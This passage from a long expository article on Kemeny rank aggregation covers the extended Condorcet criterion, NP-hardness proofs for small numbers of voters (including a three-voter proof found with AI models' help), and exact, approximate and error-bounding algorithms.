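| a, b, c, d | 10 | 10 | yes |
| a, b, c, d, e | 10 | 10 | yes |

Once we have the table of pairwise votes, this takes little more than one look at each pair. Phung and Hamel credit Akbari and Escobedo with an algorithm for the finest partition whose running time also grows with the square of the number of alternatives.

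### The Borda rule violates the criterion

Suppose three voters rank three alternatives abc and two rank them bca. Alternative a beats both b and c by 3–2, and b beats c by 5–0. Each alternative is its own block, so the criterion requires the ranking abc. But the Borda rule gives b 7 points, a 6 and c 2, and ranks them bac. It puts b first because all five voters rank b above c but only three rank a above c, and this outweighs a's narrow majority over b.

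In this example, a would win if Borda's equal steps were replaced with points that made a second place worth less than a third of a first place. But Dwork and colleagues report that no rule that assigns fixed points to places always puts the Condorcet winner first. *Decomposition-Based Constructive Heuristics for the Linear Ordering Problem* (2026) instead applies the Borda rule recursively, which is enough to satisfy the ordinary Condorcet criterion.

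Whether the example counts against Borda depends on why we accept the extended criterion. Truchon finds it hard to resist the principle that a ranking should follow the majority on each pair wherever it can do so without contradiction. On this view, c is irrelevant to the order of a and b. A defender of Borda can reply that no voter ranks b last, while two of the five rank a last, and that the criterion does not take this into account. This is the disagreement that divided Borda and Condorcet, but the criterion limits it to pairs that no cycle connects. In the seven-voter profile, for instance, Borda ranks c above b against a 5–2 majority and still meets the criterion, because b and c are in the same block.

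### What the criterion leaves undecided

The criterion does not restrict the order within a block, so two rules that meet it can produce very different rankings. In one of Truchon's examples, seven judges rank six skaters, A to F. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats F, F beats E, and E beats A. This cycle includes all six skaters, so they form a single block and all 720 rankings meet the criterion. The Copeland rule puts A first, B and C tied for second, D and E tied for fourth, and F last. The only Kemeny order is EABCDF.

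The two rules treat E differently because of the margins. E loses to C, D and F, each by 4–3, and beats A by 6–1 and B by 4–3. With only two wins, it has a low Copeland score. But placing E first overrules three majorities with margins of 1 each, while any ranking with A above E overrules a majority with a margin of 5. The example also shows that a ranking can follow the blocks without having the neighbour property. Whichever way we break the Copeland tie between D and E, E is directly above either D or F, both of whom beat E.

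Ties can also put alternatives into the same block. If b beats c, and d ties with both, all three share a block, so the criterion does not require b to be above c. Kawashima and Sukegawa describe a stronger version that does.

A single close vote can have the same effect on a much larger scale. Suppose ten alternatives have a Condorcet ranking in which the top alternative beats the bottom one by a single vote and every other margin is at least 3. The criterion then permits only that ranking. If one voter changes sides on the top and bottom alternatives, and the other 44 majorities stay as they are, the bottom alternative beats the top one. This completes a cycle through all ten, so the criterion permits all 3,628,800 rankings.

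The Kemeny order doesn't change, because overruling the new majority adds only 1 to the Kemeny distance and breaks every cycle. But the partition no longer helps us find it, since the only block left is the whole set of alternatives.

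## How hard it is to find a Kemeny order

When a single cycle runs through all the alternatives, the obvious method is to score every ranking, but 20 alternatives have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings. Faster methods exist, but probably none is fast on every profile, because finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The usual way to prove hardness is a reduction, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

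### Finding the score, naming the winner, checking a ranking

The hardness results concern three questions. The score question is whether any ranking has a total distance of at most a given number t. The winner question is whether a given alternative comes first in some Kemeny order, and the recognition question is whether a given ranking is a Kemeny order.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that the score question is NP-complete. It is in NP because one can quickly add up a given ranking's total distance and check that it is small enough. The reduction starts from the feedback arc set problem, with every arrow weighted equally. McGarvey's construction, with two voters for each arrow, gives every arrow a margin of 2 and leaves all other pairs tied. A fast way to find a Kemeny order of this profile would therefore be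 a fast way to solve the feedback arc set problem.

The winner question seems harder, since a ranking with x at the top helps only if we know that it is a Kemeny order. But we can answer the question by asking, for every possible t, whether some ranking has a total distance of at most t, and whether some ranking with x first does. If the smallest t with a yes is the same in both cases, x comes first in some Kemeny order. None of these questions depends on the answer to another, so we could submit them all at once to an imaginary device that answers NP questions. Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel call this "parallel access to an NP oracle". In *The complexity of Kemeny elections*, Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel (2006) proved that the winner question is as hard as any problem that we can solve this way.

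For the recognition question, a "no" answer has a simple proof, namely a ranking with a smaller total distance. Problems whose "no" answers have such proofs form the class coNP. In *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) proved that recognition is coNP-complete, or among the hardest problems in this class, as the mathematician Olivier Hudry had conjectured in 2013. They start from a network of points and lines and a set of points that touches every line. Deciding whether a smaller set also touches every line is a known hard problem. They replace each point v by an arrow v → v′, and each line between v and w by the arrows v′ → w and w′ → v. Every line then produces a cycle v → v′ → w → w′ → v, which can be broken by removing either v → v′ or w → w′. The given set of points therefore corresponds to a set of arrows whose removal breaks all cycles, and the set of points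 is as small as possible exactly when the set of arrows is. Finally, they use McGarvey's voters to turn the arrows into a profile, and they turn the given set into a ranking to check.

One line was enough to prove that abcde is optimal for the seven-voter profile. But unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most computer scientists doubt, no system of short, quickly checkable proofs covers every Kemeny order. The organiser of a vote may therefore have no short proof that the announced ranking is optimal, even when it is. If it isn't, a critic who finds a better ranking can prove this by presenting it.

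### Few voters, many alternatives

In the reduction from feedback arc sets, the number of voters grows with the number of arrows. This leaves open whether the problem is hard for a few search engines that rank thousands of pages. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) reports that the number of voters needed to produce all majority relations on k alternatives grows in proportion to k/log k. A small group therefore cannot produce every majority relation, and those it cannot produce might include the ones used in a hardness proof.

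With one voter, the only Kemeny order is that voter's ranking. With two, each pair they disagree on adds 1 to the total distance of any ranking, and each pair they agree on adds nothing if the ranking follows them. The Kemeny orders are therefore all the rankings that follow the voters wherever they agree, and both ballots are among them.

Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is already hard with four voters. Bachmeier and colleagues later found a simple explanation. In any diagram of arrows, we can put a separate new alternative z in the middle of each arrow, so that x → y becomes x → z → y. This doesn't change how many arrows we must remove to break all cycles. Because every z has only one arrow pointing to it, the first halves of the arrows form separate stars, each with an x at its centre and arrows pointing outward. Two voters can produce these stars and tie on all other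 pairs if both rank each x directly above its own z's but put the stars, and the z's within each star, in opposite orders. Two more voters produce the second halves, which form stars with arrows pointing inward. Together the four voters give every arrow a margin of 2, and all other pairs tie.

Adding two voters with opposite rankings never changes the Kemeny orders, so hardness for four voters extends to every larger even number. Hardness took longer to prove for odd numbers. When the number of voters is even, most pairs can be tied, so that only the arrows the proof needs affect the result. An odd number allows no ties, and the proof must keep the extra arrows from disturbing the result. Even with no limit on the number of voters, it was an open question from 1992 to 2006 whether the feedback arc set problem is hard when there is an arrow between every two alternatives. Noga Alon proved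 that it is, and Vincent Conitzer soon found a more explicit reduction. Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's majority relations, which left only three and five voters undecided.

Conitzer's construction could not settle the three-voter case because three voters cannot produce some of its majority relations. The smallest majority relation without ties that three voters cannot produce has eight alternatives.

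### The proof for three voters

Dwork and colleagues named the three-voter case as an open problem in 2001. In July 2026 Peters proved that the score question is NP-complete for three voters, which also settles the case of five. Péter Madarasi, a mathematician in Budapest, independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, a manuscript that was essentially complete when Peters's paper appeared.

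Peters's reduction starts from the maximum cut problem. Given a network of vertices joined by edges, the task is to put each vertex on the left or the right so that as many edges as possible are cut, meaning that their ends are on opposite sides. To represent the choice of a side in the profile, Peters uses six alternatives that three voters rank AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF. All 15 majorities are 2–1. Twelve favor the alternative that comes first in the alphabet, but D beats A, E beats B, and F beats C.

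The majorities include the cycles A → B → D → A, B → C → E → B, and C → D → F → C. No two of these cycles share an arrow, so every ranking overrules at least three majorities, at least one in each cycle. Only two rankings overrule exactly three. ABCDEF overrules D over A, E over B and F over C, and DAEBFC overrules B over D, C over D and C over E. Peters makes a copy of this six-part gadget for every vertex, and reads ABCDEF as "left" and DAEBFC as "right".

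In the full construction, each letter stands for a block of M alternatives, where M is very large. All margins are 1, so a Kemeny order is a ranking that overrules the fewest majorities between alternatives. Overruling a fourth majority between blocks would add M² overruled majorities, more than any ranking could avoid elsewhere. Every member of an earlier vertex's gadget beats every member of a later one's, so a Kemeny order lists the gadgets in sequence and, within each, uses one of the two orders that overrule only three majorities between blocks.

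For each edge there are two further alternatives, ℓ and r. At the edge's first endpoint, A beats ℓ, and ℓ beats the other five blocks. If this gadget has the order ABCDEF, ℓ fits directly below A without overruling any majority there. The order DAEBFC has no such place, because any position below A is also below D, which ℓ beats. At the second endpoint, every block except F beats ℓ, so ℓ fits between E and F in ABCDEF but again has no such place in DAEBFC. The majorities elsewhere make these two gadgets equally good locations for ℓ and all others worse. So ℓ adds M less to the total of overruled majorities if at least one endpoint is on the left. The majorities involving r are set so that r adds M less if at least one endpoint is on the right.

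| Endpoints of the edge | Extra cost of ℓ | Extra cost of r | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| both left | 0 | M | M |
| one on each side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both right | M | 0 | M |

Pairs of edge alternatives can also add to the total distance, but Peters chooses M to be larger than their combined contribution. The total distance of a Kemeny order is therefore a fixed amount, minus M for every cut edge, plus a remainder smaller than M. A Kemeny order thus cuts as many edges as possible, and its total distance determines the size of the maximum cut.

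The last step is to produce these majorities with three voters. The first and third voters list the gadgets in sequence, and the second lists them in reverse. The first voter places ℓ and r inside the gadget of the edge's first endpoint, the second places them inside a gadget halfway between the endpoints, and the third places them inside the gadget of the second endpoint. At the first endpoint, the second voter then ranks ℓ above the whole gadget and the third ranks it below, so their votes cancel and the first voter decides. The first voter's order there is AℓEFBrCD, so A is the only block that beats ℓ. The same cancellation occurs at the second endpoint and at the midpoint.

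Peters found the reduction with the help of AI models. Earlier attempts to have such models prove hardness for five voters had achieved little. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, given the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, worked alone for about six hours and 45 minutes and produced a five-voter reduction. Peters had warned it not to try to produce Conitzer's majority relations with five voters, as earlier models had. This five-voter reduction was complicated, with 26 alternatives in each vertex gadget. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then made little progress on three voters, but GPT used its notes and scripts, along with the five-voter proof, to find a three-voter reduction in roughly four hours. Peters's main mathematical contribution was to simplify the three-voter reduction, for example by requiring every edge to join vertices far apart in the sequence, which removed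 many special cases. Peters and Claude models also formalized the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Madarasi also reduces from maximum cut and uses six blocks with two low-disagreement orders, but adds only one alternative per edge. This works because every vertex in the starting network has exactly four edges. If we choose a set of vertices for one side, the number of cut edges is four times the number of chosen vertices, minus two for every edge with both ends chosen. In Madarasi's profile, choosing a vertex lowers the total disagreement by 2M and each edge with both ends chosen raises it by M, so every cut edge lowers it by M/2.

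Madarasi also adapted this construction to settle the other two questions for three voters. The winner and recognition questions are as hard for any fixed number of voters from three upward as they are when the number is unlimited. Peters had thought this likely for the winner question but had not proved it.

### Majorities of more than two thirds

All the majorities in both three-voter proofs are 2–1, exactly two thirds of the voters. If every majority were larger, finding a Kemeny order would be easy. Suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each with the support of more than two thirds of n voters. Adding up the support for the three majorities gives more than 2n. But each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three, so the total cannot exceed 2n, and the cycle is impossible. Longer cycles are impossible too, because without ties the majority between two non-neighbouring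 candidates in the cycle would form a shorter cycle, and repeating this step would lead to a cycle of three. The majority relation is therefore a ranking, and it is the only Kemeny order.

The seven-voter profile comes as close to this limit as possible. The majorities in its cycle have 5, 5 and 4 supporters, which add up to exactly 2 × 7. If one more voter preferred d to b, at least one of the other two majorities would have to shrink.

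Madarasi proved that if we know only that every majority has at least a given share of the voters, the score question is NP-complete when that share is two thirds or less and easy when it is more. For five voters, the problem is therefore hard if 3–2 majorities can occur and easy if every majority is at least 4–1. With four voters and no ties, every majority is at least 3–1, which is above two thirds, so the problem is easy and the four-voter hardness proof could not have worked without ties. For three voters, and for five or more, the problem stays hard even without ties.

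### Hard profiles and ordinary ones

A share of two thirds or less does not make a particular profile hard. If the majorities form a ranking, that ranking is the Kemeny order, however narrow the majorities are. Because finding a Kemeny order is NP-hard, no method is fast on all profiles unless every problem in NP has a fast method. But we cannot infer from this worst-case result how often hard profiles occur, or how long a particular committee with 15 alternatives will have to wait.

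The profiles in the proofs also look nothing like ordinary data. For a network with ten vertices, Peters's choice of M leads to more than 878 million alternatives, and Madarasi's smaller construction still has 461,320. The proofs can allow such sizes because the number of alternatives grows only as a fixed power of the size of the network. The proofs also depend on huge blocks of interchangeable alternatives and on cycles placed exactly where they are needed, and nothing suggests that judges or search engines produce such patterns.

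Any set of margins is the sum of two parts, and Zwicker traced the difficulty to the cyclic part, which consists of flows around cycles. In the other part, each margin is the difference between two scores, one for each alternative, so it cannot contain a cycle. Among b, c and d in the seven-voter profile, the margins around the cycle are 3, 3 and 1, and the cyclic part is their average, 7/3 on each arrow. Without it, b beats c by 2/3, c beats d by 2/3 and b beats d by 4/3, which gives the ranking bcd. If a profile has no cyclic part, Kemeny's rule agrees with Borda's, so adding up points is enough to find a Kemeny order. A cyclic part is therefore necessary for hardness, but it isn't sufficient, since this small example has one and is easy to solve.

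Regular patterns in the voters' preferences don't always help, however. Peters cites a proof that the problem remains hard even if voters and alternatives have positions on a plane and every voter ranks nearer alternatives higher. The best way to find out whether a real profile is manageable is therefore to try it. In *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier used data from web searches and sports competitions and found exact Kemeny orders for profiles with more than 100 alternatives.

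## Computing a Kemeny order exactly or approximately

An exact method needs only the table of pairwise votes, so extra voters add little to the running time once the table is complete. The running time depends mainly on how many alternatives there are and how badly the majorities conflict. The standard procedure splits the profile into blocks, settles as many pairs as possible inside each block, and then searches for the best order. If a block is still too large to search, we have to use an approximation, whose error we can bound.

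### Settling pairs before the search

Finding the finest Condorcet partition comes first because the work it takes grows only with the square of the number of alternatives. In earlier experiments that Akbari and Escobedo review, such partitions made exact methods up to 35 times faster. But in some profiles the alternatives do not split at all, and in others most of them stay in one block.

Inside a block, the cycles prevent a simple majority from settling the order of a pair, but a larger majority sometimes can. The three-quarters rule of Betzler and colleagues applies to an alternative x if, for every other alternative, at least three quarters of the voters agree on whether it belongs above or below x. Every Kemeny order then places each of the others on the side of x where that majority ranks it. This holds because, if three quarters of the voters rank u above x and three quarters rank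 x above v, at least half do both, and so rank u above v. Moving u above x and v below x therefore never increases the distance on the pair u and v, and it lowers the total distance on the pairs that include x.

The same overlap explains why the rule rarely helps after the first step. If more than half of the voters rank u above v whenever u belongs above x and v belongs below it, the Condorcet partition has already separated the candidates above x from those below. Akbari and Escobedo report that the rule can never split a partitioned profile further, but there is a small exception when the partition requires strict majorities. If two voters rank xyz, one yzx and one zxy, then x beats y and y beats z by 3–1 each, while x and z tie. The tie keeps all three in one block, but the three-quarters rule gives the order xyz. The exception requires majorities of exactly three quarters, so it can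 occur only when the number of voters is divisible by four.

Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, settle one pair at a time instead. Suppose that x beats y, and let Z be the set of alternatives that might stand between them in a ranking with y above x. At the start, Z contains all the others. If some number p from 0 to 1 satisfies

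m(x, y) > sum over all z in Z of max(0, p × m(y, z) + (1 − p) × m(z, x)),

then x is above y in every Kemeny order.

To prove this, suppose a ranking has y above x, with a set K of alternatives between them. Moving y down to just below x lowers the total distance by m(x, y) minus the sum of m(y, z) over z in K. Moving x up to just above y lowers it by m(x, y) minus the sum of m(z, x) over z in K. The average of these two savings, with weights p and 1 − p, is at least the left side of the condition minus the right side, which is positive. So at least one of the moves lowers the total distance, and the ranking is not a Kemeny order.

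In the block {b, c, d} of the seven-voter profile, b beats c by a margin of 3, and only d could stand between them. Since c's margin over d is 3 and d's margin over b is 1, choosing p = 0 makes the right side 1, and b must be above c. The same calculation with p = 1 puts c above d. Together these results put b above d, although d beats b, so combining the test with transitivity can settle a pair against its own majority. Each settled pair can also remove alternatives from Z for other pairs, so the test is worth repeating until it settles no new pairs.

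An earlier rule by Robin Milosz and Sylvie Hamel amounts to fixing p at one half. That rule is enough for the seven voters, but it would fail in a group of nine where b's margin over c is 3, c's margin over d is 5 and d's margin over b is 1. With p = 1/2, the right side would be 3, which is not less than b's margin over c, while p = 0 would give 1.

Fixing p at one half also leads to a rule that needs no calculation beyond a percentage. Suppose that a share s of the n voters rank x above y. None of them can rank y above z and also z above x, so together they add nothing positive to m(y, z) + m(z, x), and each of the other voters adds at most 2. Every z therefore contributes at most (1 − s)n to the right side. With k alternatives there are at most k − 2 such z, and the condition holds whenever

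s > 1 − 1/k.

This threshold comes from *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes*. The proof there loses a factor of two in one line, but the argument above gives the same result. With 20 alternatives, the rule requires more than 95 percent of the voters to agree. In a block of three, it requires just over two thirds, so the 5–2 majorities (71 percent) for b over c and for c over d are enough to give bcd. The threshold is close to the best possible. For any even k and any share up to 1 − 2/k, some profile has that share of voters ranking x above y while every Kemeny order has y above x.

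### How many pairs the rules settle

Phung and Hamel tested their 2025 rule on random and real profiles. They generated the random ballots around a fixed reference ranking, with each ballot's probability proportional to θ raised to the power of its Kendall tau distance from the reference. The voters nearly agree when θ is small, and their ballots become almost completely random as θ approaches 1. The table shows averages over 100 profiles per row, each with 500 alternatives and ten voters. For the last column, they recomputed the partition and let every settled pair override the majority.

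| θ | Pairs settled | Largest block of the Condorcet partition | Largest block after settling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 27 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 99.5% | 58 | 29 |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 206 | 58 |
| 0.90 | 98.3% | 484 | 272 |
| 0.95 | 94.5% | 500 | 499 |

The share of settled pairs can be misleading about how much work remains. At θ = 0.95 the rule settles more than nine pairs in ten, yet nearly all the alternatives stay in one block because the few thousand open pairs link them. The gain is largest in the middle rows, where the Condorcet partition alone does badly but the voters still agree on many pairs.

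A relaxed version of the rule also accepts some pairs for which the two sides of the condition are equal. It guarantees only that at least one Kemeny order remains possible, which is enough if we need just one. It cannot accept all such pairs, because together they may exclude every Kemeny order. Phung and Hamel therefore choose a set of alternatives and accept only pairs that place a member of the set above a non-member. At θ = 0.90, this reduces the average size of the largest block from 272 to 155.

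The real profiles came from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Phung and Hamel compared methods on 3,845 profiles that had at least 20 alternatives and a largest Condorcet block of 3 to 200 members. For profiles with more than 160 alternatives, the relaxed rule settled an average of 97 to 99 percent of the pairs. Its lowest average was 70 percent, on six profiles with at most 80 alternatives and nearly random ballots.

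### Dynamic programming over sets

For a block of up to 20 or 30 alternatives, we can find the best order without scoring every order. Whichever alternative comes last, the others must be in an order that is best for them alone, since their positions relative to the last one are already fixed. Let D(S) be the smallest total distance for a set S of alternatives, with D = 0 for a single alternative. Then

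D(S) = the minimum, over all x in S, of [D(S without x) + sum of N(x, y) over the other y in S].

The sum is the cost of placing x last, because every voter who ranks x above y disagrees with that. Starting with the pairs and working up to the whole block, we compute D once for each set and note which alternative came last. The block {b, c, d} takes four steps:

| Set | Cost for each choice of last alternative | D | Best order |
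|---|---|---|---|
| {b, c} | b: 5; c: 2 | 2 | bc |
| {c, d} | c: 5; d: 2 | 2 | cd |
| {b, d} | b: 3; d: 4 | 3 | db |
| {b, c, d} | b: 2 + 5 + 3 = 10; c: 3 + 2 + 5 = 10; d: 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 | 8 | bcd |

In the last row, placing d last gives 2 disagreements from the best order of b and c, 4 from the voters who rank d above b, and 2 from those who rank d above c.

A block of 20 alternatives has about a million subsets but 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Each further alternative doubles the number of subsets, so 30 alternatives have about a billion and 40 about a trillion. Bredereck (2009), in *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, combined data reduction with an algorithm that is efficient when there are few alternatives, and computed exact Kemeny orders for real profiles with up to 30 alternatives.

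Other algorithms are fast when the voters largely agree, rather than when there are few alternatives. *Computing Kemeny Rankings, Parameterized by the Average KT-Distance*, by Betzler, Fellows and colleagues, gives one whose running time is 16ᵈ times a polynomial, where d is the average distance between two ballots, rounded up. This is fast when d is 1 or 2, even with many alternatives. For the seven voters, the average distance is about 4.4, so d is 5 and the first factor is 16⁵, more than a million, although there are only 120 rankings to compare.

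### Integer programming

Larger blocks usually go to a general-purpose solver. For every ordered pair of alternatives, let c(x, y) be 1 if x is above y in the collective ranking and 0 otherwise. The task is to minimize

the sum, over all pairs {x, y}, of c(x, y) × N(y, x) + c(y, x) × N(x, y)

subject to two kinds of constraint:

c(x, y) + c(y, x) = 1 for every pair, and

c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1 for every three different alternatives, in both directions around the triangle.

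The objective is to minimize the total distance. If a triangle constraint fails, all three of its variables are 0, meaning y is above x, z above y, and x above z. The constraints therefore exclude every cycle of three. Any longer cycle without ties contains a cycle of three, so the remaining solutions are exactly the rankings.

A solver first lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. If every value in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution is a Kemeny order. If not, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and solves the relaxed problem again in each. It abandons a branch if the relaxed minimum there is no better than a ranking it has already found.

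The number of triangle constraints is k(k−1)(k−2)/3, which is 323,400 for 100 alternatives and more than 41 million for 500, so writing down the problem can take as long as solving it. A settled pair speeds up both tasks because its variables become constants. Phung and Hamel measured the effect with the commercial solver Gurobi on a group of PrefLib profiles that had more than 160 alternatives and the ballots closest to random. Gurobi took about 41 seconds on average to set up and solve the problem when given only the Condorcet partition. With the settled pairs it took about two seconds, including the time to find them.

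These results extend exact methods to much larger profiles. Akbari and Escobedo list five earlier studies whose largest exactly solved profiles had between 14 and 210 alternatives. Phung and Hamel used a laptop to solve PrefLib profiles with up to about a thousand alternatives, and only four profiles exceeded their five-minute limit on solving time. But the number of alternatives is a poor guide to difficulty. Among 2,400 random profiles with just 100 alternatives, another four exceeded the limit, all with five voters and θ = 0.98. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, likewise describe exact methods as computationally demanding for a few hundred alternatives, especially when the voters disagree.

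Ali and Meila (2011) compared many algorithms experimentally. In the range of profiles they considered most interesting, the integer program, local search, and a branching method cut short to save time were among the strongest.

### Approximations and their guarantees

An approximation has a factor of 2 if, for every profile, the total distance of its ranking is at most twice the minimum. The simplest way to achieve this is to choose the ballot with the smallest total distance to all the ballots. Let r be a Kemeny order, let dᵢ be its distance to voter i's ballot, and let T be the sum of these distances. By the triangle inequality, the ballots of voters i and j are at most dᵢ + dⱼ apart. Summing over all ordered pairs of different voters gives at most 2(n − 1)T, because each dᵢ appears 2(n − 1) times. The average total distance of a ballot is therefore at most 2(n − 1)T/n, which is at most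 2T, and the best ballot is at least as good as the average. Among the seven voters' ballots, the best is abcde, which happens to be the Kemeny order.

The Borda rule has an approximation factor of 5. Sorting by Borda points is the same as sorting by average position, where an alternative's position is the number of others above it. Let T now be the average distance between the Kemeny order and a ballot. An alternative's position in the Kemeny order can differ from its average position only because some voters disagree with the Kemeny order on pairs that include it. Each disagreement affects two alternatives, so these differences add up to at most 2T. No ranking has a smaller sum of differences from the average positions than the Borda ranking, so its sum is also at most 2T. The positions in the Kemeny and Borda rankings therefore differ by at most 4T in total. Two rankings never disagree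 on more pairs than the total difference in their positions, and each such pair adds at most 1 to the average distance to a ballot. The Borda ranking's average distance is therefore at most T + 4T = 5T.

Random-pivot sorting, or KwikSort, picks an alternative at random as the pivot, puts the alternatives that beat it above it and those it beats below it, and repeats this on each side. For the seven voters, the result depends on which of b, c and d is chosen as pivot first. If it is c, b goes above and d below, which gives the Kemeny order abcde. If it is b or d, the result is adbce or acdbe, each with a total distance of 22. The average total distance is therefore about 21.3. In general, the average is at most twice the minimum.

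| Method | Factor | Does a Condorcet winner always come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Borda rule | 5 | no |
| Copeland rule | 4 | yes |
| Best ballot | 2 | no |
| Random pivots | 2 on average | yes |
| Better of random pivots and a random ballot | 11/7 on average | no |
| Better of pivots using the linear program and a random ballot | 4/3 on average | no |
| Approximation scheme | 1 + ε for any chosen ε > 0 | no |

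Akbari and Escobedo explain that combining pivots with ballots works because each does well on the profiles where the other does badly. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy's 2007 approximation scheme, in the last row, gets as close to the minimum as we like in polynomial time. But its running time is doubly exponential in 1/ε, which makes it impractical for small errors. By contrast, *Improved Combinatorial Approximation for Feedback Arc Set and Rank Aggregation* (Ostovari and Zarei, 2026) presents a method with a factor of 3 whose expected running time grows only slightly faster than the number of alternatives.

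These factors describe the worst case, and for many profiles they exclude few if any rankings. The worst ranking for the seven voters is edcba, with a total distance of 50, which is only 2.5 times the minimum of 20. A factor of 5 therefore permits all 120 rankings. In general, such a factor excludes a ranking only if the Kemeny order goes against fewer than a sixth of all the pairwise votes. The Borda ranking is much better than its guarantee, with a total distance of 22 or 23, depending on how the tie is broken.

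A small total distance doesn't guarantee the right winner either. Suppose three voters rank awbc, bwca and cwab. Alternative w beats each of the others by 2–1, so it is the Condorcet winner, but no ballot ranks it first. Yet each ballot has a total distance of 8, only 14 percent more than the 7 of the Kemeny order wabc. Someone who needs a reliable winner should at least find the Condorcet partition and use the approximation only within its blocks.

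Akbari and Escobedo's Approximate Condorcet Partitioning builds on this idea. It groups the alternatives in a large block by Copeland score, merges neighbouring groups up to a size limit, and solves each piece exactly if it is small enough. On 113 profiles with up to 2,820 alternatives, most of its rankings were within 2 percent of the minimum. The error comes from splitting the block, since the best order may need to mix alternatives from different pieces.

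In *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, Phung and Hamel (2026) tested whether settling pairs first reduces this error. With 50 alternatives, 20 voters, θ = 0.9 and at most 12 alternatives per piece, the original method exceeded the minimum by 0.54 percent on average and found a Kemeny order for 36 of 100 profiles. Settling pairs first with the relaxed rule reduced the average excess to 0.03 percent and found a Kemeny order for 92 profiles. With only four voters, neither version found a Kemeny order for any profile, and the excess was 6.4 percent for the original method and 2.1 percent when pairs were settled first.

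### When some pairs have a fixed order

The 2026 paper is mainly about a problem in which certain pairs must appear in a given order, whatever the voters prefer. In biology, for example, the "voters" may be noisy laboratory measurements, and researchers may learn later that one step of a pathway always precedes another. The task is to find the ranking with the smallest total distance among those that keep the fixed pairs in order.

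One obvious approach is to count every fixed pair as a win in the Copeland rule, or as a unanimous vote in the Borda rule. Phung and Hamel proved that the adapted rules keep their approximation factors of 4 and 5, respectively, measured against the best ranking that respects the fixed pairs. But the resulting rankings may violate those pairs. Suppose x must be above y, but x loses to every other alternative and y beats them all. Under the adapted Copeland rule, x scores one point for its fixed win and y scores one for each of the other alternatives, so y ranks above x if there are at least two others.

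To avoid this, they solve the relaxed integer program with c(x, y) = 1 for each fixed pair, and then sort the alternatives in decreasing order of the sum of c(x, z) over all z. If x must be above y, then c(y, x) = 0, and the triangle constraint c(y, x) + c(x, z) + c(z, y) ≥ 1 implies that c(x, z) is at least c(y, z) for every other z. Since c(x, y) = 1, x's sum is larger than y's by at least 1, so x is ranked above y. This method has an approximation factor of 4. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before adding also respects the fixed pairs, but raises the proven factor to 8.

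### Repairing an approximate ranking

When no pairs are fixed, any approximation algorithm can be followed by local Kemenization, a fast insertion method from Dwork and colleagues. This step never raises the total distance, so the original ranking's approximation factor still holds, and the resulting ranking meets the extended Condorcet criterion.

In the example with three voters, start from the ballot awbc. The method first places a, then puts w above it because w beats a by 2–1. It then puts b below a and c below b, because a beats b and b beats c. The result is wabc, which puts the Condorcet winner w back in first place and reduces the total distance from 8 to 7. Inserting k alternatives takes at most k(k−1)/2 comparisons.

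The repair doesn't help if the improvement requires moving an alternative past several others at once. For the seven voters, it leaves acdbe unchanged, with a total distance of 22. Phung and Hamel's 2026 paper describes a stronger repair that cuts the ranking into short segments of equal length and replaces each with a Kemeny order of its members. It then shifts the cuts by half a segment and repeats the process. With segments of three, the first round checks acd and changes nothing. After a shift by one place, the segment is cdb, which becomes bcd, giving abcde. The second round succeeds because the whole cycle lies within one segment. For a fixed segment length, the running time is proportional to the number of alternatives.

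### Bounding the error

We can judge an approximate ranking without knowing the minimum total distance if we have a lower bound on it. The sum of the smaller counts over all pairs is such a bound, by the identity that Peters uses, and it is 19 for the seven voters. The ranking acdbe has a total distance of 22, so it is at most 22/19 − 1, or about 16 percent, above the minimum. The true excess is 10 percent. Romano and colleagues use a version of this bound for rankings with ties, and note that the minimum equals the bound only if the best choices for the individual pairs together form a ranking.

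We can use cycles to raise the bound. Every ranking overrules at least one majority in each cycle, so we can add the cycle's smallest margin to the sum. We can do this for several cycles at once, provided that no two of them share a majority. The cycle b, c, d adds 1, which raises the bound to 20. The total distance of abcde is also 20, so it is a Kemeny order. For large profiles, we can also use the minimum of the relaxed integer program as a bound. It is always at least as high as the sum of the smaller counts, but takes longer to compute.

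We can estimate the error more closely using settled pairs. Phung and Hamel proved in 2026 that if an approximate ranking respects every settled pair and orders every sufficiently small block optimally, only the open pairs in the larger blocks can contribute to its error. We add up the overruled margins for those pairs and divide by any lower bound on the minimum to get the largest possible percentage error. Akbari and Escobedo calculated an error factor for each of their 113 profiles, and every one was lower than the best general guarantee available.

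If a ranking's total distance equals a lower bound on the total for all rankings, it is a Kemeny order and the search can stop. Other rankings may have the same total, so it may not be the only Kemeny order.

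## Handling ties and several optimal rankings

The word "tie" can mean three things here. A majority vote between x and y is tied if as many voters rank x above y as y above x. A ranking contains a tie if it places two alternatives level, whether on a ballot or in the result. Several rankings tie as Kemeny orders if they share the smallest total distance. These can occur separately. For example, the strict ballots abc, bca and cab produce no tied majority but three Kemeny orders.

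### Tied majorities

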